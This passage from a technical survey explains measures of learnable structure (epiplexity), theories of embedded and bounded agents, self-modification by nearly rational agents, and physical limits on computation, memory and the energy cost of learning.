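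A more extreme case is a secure generator that stretches a random 128-bit seed into a megabyte, or 8 million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 128 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most the length of the generator plus the seed, perhaps a few thousand bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for any polynomial-time learner, such output has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy, here about 8 million bits, and an epiplexity of little more than a small constant. As with keyed functions, a fast model that did noticeably better would break the generator. For a learner with time to try all 2^128 seeds, the best model would contain the generator, giving an epiplexity of perhaps a few thousand bits and a time-bounded entropy of about 128 bits.

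Adding a time limit to Kolmogorov complexity would give a different answer from epiplexity, because the generator itself is fast. Under epiplexity, the model has to calculate the probability of the data without access to the seed.

Noguer i Alonso (2026), who applies epiplexity to markets in *Financial Epiplexity*, notes that it is close to *sophistication*, an older measure of the structured part of a string. Sophistication ignores computing time, but Finzi and colleagues show that simply adding a time limit makes it useless, because a short program that runs any other program until a timer expires could then count as the "structure" of every string.

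Researchers have proved little about how much epiplexity data can have. Finzi and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions exist, some sources produce data whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. For a megabyte, that logarithm is only 23. The evidence for larger amounts comes from experiments.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks of various sizes and look for the one that gives the shortest total description. They estimate how much a network has learned from its *loss*, the average number of bits it needs to encode each token (a small unit of data, such as a letter or a pixel), because counting its stored numbers would greatly overstate the amount. In the simpler of their two methods, the estimate is the area under the training loss curve and above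 the final loss.

Suppose the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over the first 400,000 tokens and then stays level. Over those tokens, the loss averages one bit above its final level, so the estimated epiplexity, which is the area between the loss curve and that level, is 400,000 bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls almost immediately.

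The other method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network, and counts the bits needed to specify each sample to someone who already has the student. This gives an actual code for the student with a known running time, but the method usually takes two to ten times as long as the simpler one. The simpler method tends to give estimates several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets alike, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the absolute figures. The rankings still depend on the kind of network, because a very different program might describe the same data in far fewer bits.

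### Computation can create something to learn

Finzi and colleagues use the two quantities to explain three apparent paradoxes. According to classical theory, a fixed calculation cannot increase the Shannon entropy of its input, and can raise its Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of the program. Yet AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, while AlphaZero's network holds tens of millions of learned numbers.

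They tested a simpler case with a row of 64 cells, each holding 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Networks saw a starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later:

| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Hardly falls | High | Low |
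| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the row has just shifted 48 places. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks made no progress. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel and collide, and a network can gradually learn how they behave. The three programs differ only in the eight bits that specify the rule, so the length of an environment's program is a poor guide to how much a limited agent can learn from it.

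### The order of the data matters

For a learner with limited computing time, the total information in two items can depend on which comes first, although in classical theory it doesn't. Such a learner can easily predict the product of two large primes after seeing the primes, but it can't predict the primes after seeing the product. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a suitable one-way function, the total time-bounded entropy depends on whether the input or the output comes first.

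They also trained networks on games from the chess website Lichess. Some networks saw the moves followed by the final position, and others saw the final position followed by the moves. The first order is easier because the moves determine the position. In the reverse order, a network has to infer how the game could have reached that position. With enough computing, the reverse order gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. With little computing, the difference disappeared, probably because the networks learned only surface statistics that both orders share.

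After further training on 50,000 examples of each new task, networks trained on the two orders solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the reverse-order network was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. So a higher loss does not always mean that a network has learned less that is useful.

### A model can contain more than the program that made the data

The third paradox concerns the view that a model trained to predict data can at best reproduce the process that generated them. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, in which a model reads a murder mystery until the detective is about to name the culprit. To predict the name, the model must work it out from the clues, whereas the author may have chosen the murderer first and never had to solve the case.

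One experiment applied rule 30 to a row of 32 cells for four steps and hid up to five of the starting cells. The generating program only had to run the rule and delete some bits. A network predicting the result had to infer the hidden cells from the part of the result it had already seen. The computation the network needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and the estimated epiplexity also rose.

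Another experiment used sequences made from eight symbols. Each sequence had its own table of probabilities for which symbol would follow which. Networks given the whole table only had to look up the probabilities, while those given none of it had to estimate them from the sequence so far. Epiplexity was highest when part of the table was missing, because the networks then needed both methods.

A tight computing budget can also force a learner to use a longer program. Finzi and colleagues had networks predict the result of running rule 54 for 64 steps, either directly or by writing out 16 rows, each four steps after the last. At low budgets, direct prediction worked better, and epiplexity rose as the networks learned more about the moving patterns. Above a certain budget, writing out the intermediate rows suddenly gave a much shorter total description, and epiplexity fell sharply, probably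 because the network had learned the simple rule itself.

Chess shows the same trade-off on a larger scale. A short program can play perfectly by exhaustive search, whereas AlphaZero needs a large network to play well in a reasonable time. This supports the suspicion, raised by Legg's small but extremely slow predictor, that capable agents with little time have to be large, but there is no general theorem to that effect. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the best model can be than the program that generated the data, but they have not proved it.

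### One environment, different agents

Because epiplexity depends on the computing budget, agents with different budgets can learn different amounts from the same environment. For natural data, Finzi and colleagues expect agents with more computing to find more structure, as long as their budgets stay far below what simulating the underlying physics would take. They roughly estimate the rate from published *scaling laws*, formulas for how a network's loss falls as the network and its training data grow. For text, when computing is scarce compared with the data, epiplexity grows roughly as the 0.19th power of the computing budget. An agent with a thousand times the computing of another would extract only about four times as much structure from the same text.

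If computing is unlimited but the data are not, their estimate levels off at

S = (β / (1 − β)) × D0^β × D^(1 − β)

where D is the number of tokens, β describes how fast more data reduce the loss, and D0 is a constant for the type of data. With their values for a trillion tokens of text, this comes to about 11 gigabytes of structure, or 3% of the total description. For small images, 32 pixels on a side, it comes to about 0.6 gigabytes. (Both figures come from the simpler method, so they are probably too high.) In direct measurements with a much smaller budget, text also had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then images, where more than 99% of the information was random.

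A larger learner does not always extract more from data. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) studies language models that generate their own training problems. The estimated learnable information first rose and then fell as the size of the model solving the problems increased. The paper suggests that beyond a certain size the model memorised the answers instead of learning patterns.

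These figures all describe fixed datasets, whereas an agent's observations also depend on what it does. Epiplexity is therefore more useful for describing what an agent can learn from data it has already collected than for deciding how it should collect data. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) relates the amount learned to the energy used.

### Does more structure make a learner more general?

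Finzi and colleagues hope that what a network learns from data with high epiplexity will also be useful for tasks nobody planned for, though they say this is not guaranteed. Their chess result supports the idea, but *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) calls it "largely untested".

Su and colleagues trained a separate language model on each of five types of text. Models trained on text with higher epiplexity did better on seven other tasks, with a correlation of 0.88, though that is based on only five data points. They then built a method that repeatedly chooses the text expected to add the most epiplexity. With this method, a model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% accuracy on ten tasks, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier method and 42.2% with no selection. For a model about a tenth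 the size, the new method and the best earlier one performed almost equally well.

They also trained a text generator to produce data with high epiplexity. Training a language model on its output raised the model's score on a set of language tasks from 73.9 to 76.7. Text from an untrained copy of the generator raised the score to 76.0, so most of the gain had little to do with optimising epiplexity.

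*PRECOCIAL* (2026) compares 26 programs that generate artificial training data. Networks first trained on data with higher epiplexity tended to predict ordinary text better later (a rank correlation of 0.64), while the randomness of the data made no clear difference. Epiplexity was less useful for choosing between similar programs. In two of three searches for better programs, data from an intermediate program had higher epiplexity than data from the final one but gave worse results.

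The main objection is that a learner can extract a lot of structure that is irrelevant to its task. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with two artificial datasets. The first had a rich, regular background but few examples of the pattern that mattered for a later test, while the second had a simpler background and many such examples. By Li's measure, the learner extracted more structure from the first dataset in all three runs. Yet test accuracy was higher with the second dataset in two of the runs, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and almost equal in the third.

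Li's experiment tests epiplexity only indirectly, because it scores a dataset by how low the loss gets rather than by the area under the loss curve. A dataset that repeats one word endlessly would get an excellent score but have almost no epiplexity. The objection still holds, however. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) makes a similar point about a formula that other researchers use to approximate epiplexity. It constructs two representations of the same images that get identical scores, although one allows perfect classification and the other is no better than guessing.

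Choosing a specialised agent's training data by testing the agent on its task makes more sense than choosing it by epiplexity. Epiplexity would be most useful for a general agent, whose future tasks nobody can list, but that is also the case where epiplexity's usefulness is hardest to check.

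## What changes when the agent is part of a world larger than itself?

For both AIXI and bounded-optimal programs, the machine that computes the agent is outside the environment, so nothing in the environment can damage it, overwrite its memory or cut its power. This is unrealistic. A real parcel robot has its processor on the depot floor, where a heavy box could fall on it, and an agent that can't represent this possibility may take serious risks with its own hardware. An *embedded agent* is one whose memory and computation are part of the environment it acts in. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring proposed what they called the first formal measure of intelligence for such agents.

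### Moving the agent into its environment

"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" begins by combining the Legg–Hutter measure with bounded optimality. The agent gets t computing steps per round and l bits of memory for its code and working data. In each round it outputs an action and the program it will run in the next round, so it can rewrite itself. If it doesn't finish in time, a default output is used. No algorithm can find the best agent in general, but the best agent is itself an ordinary program because it has to fit within l bits and t steps.

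Next, they move the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent now only proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. The environment might accept the proposal, flip a few bits or erase everything. The agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations, because the environment can read and write its memory directly. Such an agent could in principle predict that its engineers will install faster code next week. AIXI can't make such predictions, and a Gödel machine could manage only a restricted version in which outsiders submit new code, possibly with a proof that it is better.

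At this point an unlimited outside computer still runs the agent's code and returns the results instantly. Orseau and Ring finally remove that too, and let the environment compute the agent by its own laws, much as physics runs a brain. The limit t disappears, because the environment determines how much computing gets done. Only l remains, as the greatest length of the initial program, or the number of bits that programmers are ready to write. The final definition is

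π* = the initial program π_1 of at most l bits with the highest V(π_1)

V(π_<t) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_<t) × [ γ_t u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t) ]

Here π_t is everything in the agent's memory at step t, and π_<t is the sequence of earlier contents. The sum runs over all possible values of π_t, and ρ gives the probability that the environment produces each one. The utility u, between 0 and 1, measures how good the history is up to step t, and γ_t is the weight of that step. A designer writes the starting bits, the environment determines how they change, and the score is the expected weighted sum of the utility at each step.

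Once the environment can read the agent's code, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, some environment gives it zero reward forever and gives all others full reward. Under the Legg–Hutter measure, two programs with the same policy always get the same score, but here one could get full reward and the other none because their code differs. Such environments matter less if the measure gives most of the weight to simple environments, because an environment that singles out one long, patternless program needs an equally long description.

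### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, an endless grid of live and dead cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are. Some small patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid.

An initial program of 10,000 bits would fill a square of 100 by 100 cells, and the designer has no control over the cells outside it. Part of the square is the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 at every step while the heart keeps its pattern, and 0 otherwise. The heart might be a block of four live cells, which never changes if left alone. A block in an otherwise empty square is therefore an agent, but a poor one, because a glider can destroy it. A better square would contain machinery that detects gliders and deflects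 them, or moves the heart out of the way. Orseau and Ring suggest that if the square is large enough, the best design may have to learn about its surroundings and react intelligently, but they did not construct such a design.

The agent need not store its goal anywhere, because the utility function is part of the definition, not the program. The agent's boundary can also blur, since the heart may drift out of its original square. Orseau and Ring admit that solving their equation for our world would take far more insight into ρ, the laws of the universe, than anyone has.

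### A standard applied from outside

An agent must be smaller than the environment that contains it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) conclude in *Embedded Agency* that such an agent can't store an accurate, detailed model of its world, so it can't use the usual Bayesian method of starting with a collection of complete hypotheses and ruling some out. *Embedded World-Models*, a part of the same work published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that Orseau's definition depends on a sort of super-intelligent designer who surveys reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it. An agent already in the world can't do this, and the definition gives it no way to form beliefs or weigh its options.

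The objection is correct, but it applies equally to bounded optimality, which also compares programs from outside. Orseau and Ring count this as an advantage. The best agent reasons about itself only as far as that helps it in its environment, and defining it doesn't require solving the paradoxes of self-reference. Their equation defines the best agent within a given limit, but it offers little help to an engineer who wants to design one.

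A theory of how embedded agents should reason faces several obstacles besides the size of the world. A complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent. Even a short description of the world may not help much. A Bayesian reasoner is supposed to know all the consequences of its beliefs, but an agent that knew the Game of Life's one-sentence rule and the whole starting grid could work out only a few of the consequences. Predictions can also change what they describe. In MIRI's example, someone maps an unfinished road, and the builders will see the map and deliberately build something different, so no map can be accurate however much memory the mapmaker has.

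### Too small for the best policy

Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) summarises Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* that, for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent couldn't represent the best policy even with infinite data. Javed's main conclusion was that algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning are promising in such worlds. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) similarly describes long-lived agents in "a vastly more complex world".

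Suppose parcels reach the robot in long batches. In half the batches 90% of the parcels go north, and in the other half only 10% do. The robot has one bit of memory for predicting where the next parcel will go. If it always makes the same guess, it will be right half the time. If it guesses that the next parcel will go the same way as the last one, it will be right about 82% of the time.

In this example, the robot has to keep adapting even though the depot's rules never change, because it can't store a policy that covers both kinds of batch. In 2007 Sutton, Koop and Silver showed in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that following whichever answer is currently best can beat every algorithm that converges on a fixed one, even when the problem stays the same. They demonstrated this on a small artificial problem and made the same point with the game of Go.

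*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) considers a series of increasingly complex worlds and a decision-maker whose memory also grows. If the memory grows faster than the complexity, the lowest achievable loss falls to zero. Otherwise, under a further assumption about the worlds, performance eventually gets worse despite the added memory.

### A proof that the agent is always smaller

Researchers usually create a big world by imposing a limit on the agent, such as a cap on its memory. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that these caps can be arbitrary and hard to apply, and may limit how much an agent gains from greater capacity. The paper instead derives the limit from the agent being embedded in its environment.

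Lewandowski and colleagues consider environments, such as the Game of Life, that are both *universal* and *local*. Universal means able to carry out any computation, and local means that every part follows the same rule and depends at each step only on a finite neighbourhood. An agent is a finite group of cells, some serving as inputs, some as outputs and the rest as internal state. They prove that, if the inputs form the complete boundary of the internal state, this arrangement is equivalent to an ordinary agent acting in an environment it can only partly observe.

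An agent made of finitely many cells has limited capacity because it has finitely many states. With 20 internal cells it has about a million, so if its input stays constant, it must start repeating within about a million steps. The agent also can't observe the world in full detail, since it has a minimum size and may need several steps of the environment to complete one of its own. Prediction also gets harder the further ahead the agent looks. In the Game of Life, a cell's value 100 steps from now depends on the current values of 40,401 cells.

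The proof is sound, but it does not show that any useful task needs more states than the agent has, and an agent with 100 internal cells already has 10^30. Whether the world is big in Javed and Sutton's sense still depends on the task.

To make the limit matter, Lewandowski and colleagues introduce an objective they call *interactivity*:

I_T = K(next T steps of behaviour) − K(next T steps of behaviour, given the past)

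K is Kolmogorov complexity, and "behaviour" includes both inputs and outputs. Interactivity is high when the agent's future is complex by itself but simple to someone who has seen its past. For an agent that chooses left or right at each step, and ignoring small constants, three kinds of behaviour would score as follows:

| Next 1,000 steps | Bits to describe them | Bits given the past | Interactivity |
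|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| New coin toss each step | 1,000 | 1,000 | Near 0 |
| Repeat of a random 1,000-step routine | 1,000 | Near 0 | 1,000 |

Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that interactivity measures the capability for continually adaptive behaviour. The last row is a problem for this idea because a machine that plays the same recording over and over gets the top score without adapting to anything.

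They also argue that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity. This is right for an agent that generates all its own behaviour, but their proof seems to fail when inputs come from outside. If a loudspeaker repeats the same million random bits and a robot with one bit of memory copies each one, the robot's interactivity over a million steps is about a million bits.

### What the experiments found

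Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so Lewandowski and colleagues used prediction errors instead in their experiments. The agent includes a predictor of its own future behaviour. The agent's score is the total squared error of a frozen copy of the predictor, minus that of a copy that keeps learning. If the frozen copy's squared errors total 10 and the learning copy's total 4, the score is 6. The agent therefore looks for behaviour that it can't predict yet but can quickly learn to predict.

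An agent that stops learning can't do well by this measure. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies make identical errors and the score is zero. If the policy stops changing, the predictor may eventually learn it completely, and then there is nothing left to gain. But this follows from the definition of the score, and it doesn't show that an agent with some other goal has to keep learning.

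In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. The predictor was always linear, meaning that it could only compute weighted sums of its inputs. The policy was a neural network that was either purely linear or used ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and let a network represent far more functions.

The linear networks sustained their interactivity, while the performance of the ReLU networks collapsed. The linear policy learned actions that followed a slowly changing wave, which a fixed linear predictor could follow only for a short time. The ReLU policy's actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear networks wider helped slightly, and making them deeper helped a lot, even though several linear layers in a row can compute only what a single layer can. Depth probably lets the network change its one linear function more quickly.

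These results are a weak guide to designing general agents. The networks had at most four layers and looked only ten steps ahead. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that their training method can become unstable, which may explain part of the ReLU networks' failure. A linear predictor may also suit a linear policy. They speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity can learn any behaviour with an equal or lower level. This is hard to reconcile with the success of their linear network, since a linear network can't learn even to signal when exactly one of two switches is up.

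### Agents that predict themselves

An agent that shares its world with other agents may have to include itself in its predictions to predict well, because the others are predicting it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies Bayesian agents whose hypotheses describe whole "universes", including the agent. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so what it learns about itself can be evidence about others.

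The clearest effect is in the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Suppose each copy gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and its victim gets nothing. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other's will betray, since betraying earns it one or two more points whatever the other does. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe instead follow *evidential decision theory*, which means they choose the action that would be the best news about the world. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected value if the agent thinks the other is more than 71% likely to make the same choice. For an exact copy, the chance is close to 100%. Philosophers dispute whether this is rational, because the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice.

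An agent's predictions are sure to converge on the truth only if its hypotheses include the actual universe, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. This condition is hard to meet when agents predict each other. If each agent simulates the other, every simulation contains another simulation, and neither agent ever finishes.

Meulemans and colleagues avoid the loop with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. It answers at random when any definite answer would create a contradiction. Combining it with a form of Solomonoff prior gives them a universal agent that satisfies the condition. The prior also gives more weight to universes in which agents resemble each other, because two copies of a million-bit program take little more than a million bits to describe, while two unrelated programs of that length take about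 two million.

MIRI points out that agents based on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power, just as AIXI does. The construction shows that self-prediction can be consistent, but not that an agent with limited resources can do it. Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in current AI models that use a single network to predict both actions and observations. Such a model can learn rough regularities in its own behaviour without storing a complete copy of itself, but its predictions are no longer guaranteed to converge.

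### When an agent can rewrite itself

An embedded agent can often change its own program, directly or by influencing the people who maintain it. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that this ability is harmless to a perfectly rational agent that foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its present goals. Such an agent has no reason to turn itself into something that would serve those goals badly.

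Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that the guarantee breaks down for an agent that is only nearly rational. Their agent can earn up to one point per step and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. Its choice at the start is imperfect, but costs it at most ε in expected discounted reward. By step t, the expected loss on all later rewards, now measured from that step, can be as large as

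min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

The second term is the most that the agent could ever earn, so a loss of that size is total.

With a 5% discount, γ is 0.95 and the maximum is 20 points. A reward 104 steps away then counts for only about 0.5% of its value today. If the agent now adopts a plan under which it will run a useless program from then on, the plan costs it less than 0.1 points by its present reckoning. An agent with an allowed error of 0.1 may therefore accept it. Making the agent more careful only delays the problem:

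| Steps from the start | Largest loss if ε = 0.1 | Largest loss if ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 1.3 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 20 | 20 |

Losses from mistaken knowledge don't compound in this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.01, it loses at most 0.4 of the 20 points, however long it runs. It keeps doing what is best by its slightly wrong standard, and won't choose a rewrite that looks worse by that standard. The loss from errors in its beliefs about the environment, or in its discount rate, also has a fixed limit.

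Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, which assume that the agent can rewrite itself completely at any step and that nobody corrects it. The result matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the agent does, because the agent never loses more than ε by its own discounted standard. But designers often add discounting only to make planning easier, and they would neither expect nor want the later losses. A Gödel machine would avoid careless rewrites, but only by searching for proofs, which takes a lot of computation.

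A less demanding safeguard would be to keep a copy of the original program and restore it from time to time. According to the same analysis, returning to the original policy loses at most ε wherever that policy is still nearly optimal, and may recover much more. But that analysis assumes the policy can consult the agent's entire history, so restoring it erases nothing the agent has learned. A small agent in a big world can't store its whole history. If it stores what it has learned in the parts of its program that it rewrites, restoring the original will erase that too.

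## How much energy must an intelligent agent use?

An agent must release some heat whenever it overwrites part of its memory, for instance when it restores an earlier version of its program. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit at room temperature. Other physical laws limit how fast an agent can compute with a given amount of energy, how many bits fit in a given space, and how quickly a large agent can react.

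### Why erasing a bit releases heat

One can derive the limit from a box that holds a single gas molecule and has a partition across the middle. The box stores one bit, which is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. To erase the bit, a machine has to leave the molecule in the left half wherever it started. The machine can remove the partition and slowly push a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. In a volume v at temperature T, the molecule exerts an average pressure of k_B T / v, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks from V to V/2 gives

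work = ∫ (k_B T / v) dv = k_B T ln 2

The walls keep the molecule at the same temperature, so all of this energy leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

A cleverer mechanism cannot erase information using less energy than Landauer's limit. Bennett (2011) explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that the laws of motion never merge two different physical histories into one. If two possible states of a memory become a single state, the information about which state it was in must move elsewhere, usually into the random motion of the surrounding molecules.

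Critics have proposed devices that follow one set of instructions when a bit is 0 and another when it is 1, so that neither set erases anything. Bennett replies that both sets of instructions end at the same point in the program, and that this merging destroys the bit just as erasing it would. He largely accepts another criticism, that Landauer's principle only restates the second law of thermodynamics, but thinks it is still useful.

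### Computing without erasing

Many logical operations destroy no information, so they don't have to release this much heat, although John von Neumann had speculated that every operation must. Flipping a bit, for example, destroys no information, because flipping it again restores the old value. AND, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, does destroy information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs.

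Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps. It keeps a record of its intermediate results, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the computation backwards to clear the record reversibly, leaving only the input and the answer. So, in principle, there is no minimum amount of heat that an agent must produce to think.

In practice, the method requires the computer to store both the record and its input. An agent that receives a new camera picture every second will eventually run out of blank memory and have to erase something. A reversible computer in contact with warm surroundings also has to run slowly to keep the heat low, because the heat per step is proportional to its speed. Bennett describes idealised machines that run at full speed without releasing any heat, but they work only in complete isolation from noise. A real machine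 makes errors and has to erase them to correct them.

### How much can one kilogram compute?

Energy also limits speed. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a physical system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least

h / 4E

seconds to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the present one, where h is Planck's constant. In quantum mechanics, a state is a combination of parts with different energies, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The state becomes distinguishable from its starting point only when the parts have moved far enough out of step, which takes longer if their energies are low.

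A system can pass through a long sequence of different states at no more than half this rate, or 2E/h states per second. An extra joule therefore adds at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second to any computer. The 2025 paper *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* proves that a system can never quite reach the limit if it has some probability of being in every one of its possible states. This applies to any warm object, because thermal noise gives each of its possible states some probability.

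In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied the rule to a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. If all its mass became usable energy, it would have 9 × 10^16 joules and could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Lloyd used the faster rate, which holds for switching back and forth between two states. Dividing the energy among more processors makes each one slower and leaves the total rate unchanged.

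To estimate the memory, Lloyd counted the states that radiation with this much energy could take in one litre, which gave about 2 × 10^31 bits. The contents would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, at more than half a billion degrees. He also considered two other one-kilogram computers:

| One-kilogram computer | Operations per second | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All mass turned into radiation, one litre | 5 × 10^50 | 2 × 10^31 |
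| Ordinary matter, one bit per atomic nucleus | 10^40 | 10^25 |
| Compressed into a black hole | 5 × 10^50 | 4 × 10^16 |

A more general limit on memory comes from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A system of radius R and energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram within a radius of five centimetres, this allows about 10^42 bits, far more than Lloyd's radiation could hold. Only black holes reach the limit exactly, as Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, points out.

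Lloyd calculated that even the radiation computer would overheat if it made more than one error in 10^10 operations. At that rate, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

### Why a larger agent reacts more slowly

A larger agent can have more memory and more energy, but no signal can cross it faster than light. An observation at one edge can't affect an action at the opposite edge until a signal has made the crossing:

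| Width of the agent | Time for light to cross | Steps one processor completes meanwhile, at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | 0.3 nanoseconds | less than one |
| 1 kilometre | 3 microseconds | 3,300 |
| The Earth | 42 milliseconds | 42 million |
| The Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 10^12 |

If the agent has to wait for a reply from its far side, these times double. An agent the size of the Earth could still choose one grasp a second for a parcel robot, but it couldn't use all its knowledge to catch a falling parcel. The parts near the parcel would have to act alone and report afterwards. The larger an agent becomes, the more it resembles a group of smaller agents that share their results, at least in a world that changes quickly.

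The same problem arises within one litre if the parts are fast enough. In Lloyd's radiation computer, each bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine. Such a machine suits work that divides into many independent pieces. A calculation in which every step depends on the last would run better on a smaller machine, but compressing a computer also reduces its memory. The extreme case is Lloyd's black hole, which no known technology could build. A signal would take about as long to travel round it as a bit would take to flip.

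### What learning must cost

An agent that learns has to change its memory, and thermal noise disturbs the memory while it does so. Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, studied a single model neuron that learns whether to fire for each of a fixed set of inputs. Training adjusts its weights, the strengths of its connections to other neurons. They proved that

information learned ≤ increase in the weights' entropy + heat released

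where each bit of information corresponds to k_B T ln 2 of heat. The information learned is how much the neuron's answers reveal about the right ones, added up over all the inputs. Suppose the neuron learns 100 independent yes-or-no answers perfectly, which is 100 bits, while the entropy of its weights rises by 40 bits. It must then release at least 60 bits' worth of heat, or 1.7 × 10^-19 joules.

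Learning slowly wastes less energy. For a neuron with one weight, applying the full training force at once releases 0.5ν² units of heat, where ν is the strength of the force. Building up the force over ten times the weight's natural settling time releases only 0.09ν². A stronger force stores the answer more reliably but releases more heat, so the most efficient neuron learns with a strong force that builds up slowly. With many inputs, the training rule that Goldt and Seifert tested never reached full efficiency, even in the limit of very slow learning, partly because it doesn't use all the information in the examples.

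Their proof doesn't cover learning methods that use feedback or a separate memory. *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (Goldt and Seifert, 2017) extends the bound to a network that learns a general rule and applies it to inputs it wasn't trained on.

What an agent remembers matters as well as how much. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, considered a physical system pushed about by a changing signal, so that its state carries some information about the signal's present value. Part of this information also helps to predict the next value. They proved that, as the signal changes, the energy wasted on average is

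k_B T × (information about the present value − information about the next value)

with information measured in natural units, of which one bit is ln 2. They call the difference "useless nostalgia".

Suppose a sensor stores whether the last parcel went north or south, and the two directions are equally common. If each parcel's direction is independent of the last, the stored bit doesn't help predict the next parcel's direction, and the sensor wastes 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per parcel. If consecutive parcels go the same way 90% of the time, the stored bit provides 0.53 bits of information about the next direction, and the waste falls to 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per parcel.

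Still and colleagues conclude that any system with a memory must predict well to be as energy-efficient as possible. This links physics to intelligence, but the result has two limits. Their formula treats only information about the signal's next value as useful, so a fact that becomes useful ten steps later can count as waste. They also assume that the system doesn't affect the signal, whereas an agent's actions change what it observes.

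### Bits per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi built on both results in February 2026 to define two measures of an agent's energy efficiency. *Epiplexity per joule* is the number of bits of new information about its environment that an agent stores per joule it uses. They define epiplexity here as information about which of several possible environments the agent is in, not as the length of a model. For example, a robot that uses 1,000 joules to find out which of 1,024 equally likely layouts a depot has learns 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per joule.

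*Empowerment per joule* measures how much control an agent has relative to the energy it uses. An agent's empowerment is the most information that its actions can carry to its later observations. A robot that can reliably put a parcel into any of eight chutes, and see where it went, has an empowerment of three bits. If each placement takes 30 joules, that is 0.1 bits per joule. Empowerment depends on what the robot's body and surroundings allow, so a robot with a poor policy can still have high empowerment.

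Their ceiling on learning follows from Goldt and Seifert's inequality. An agent learns about its environment only through its data, so it can't know more about the environment than about the data. If the agent keeps reusing its memory, and the memory's entropy is the same at the end of each cycle as at the start, then only heat can pay for what it learns. The most it can learn is

1 / (k_B T ln 2) ≈ 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule of heat

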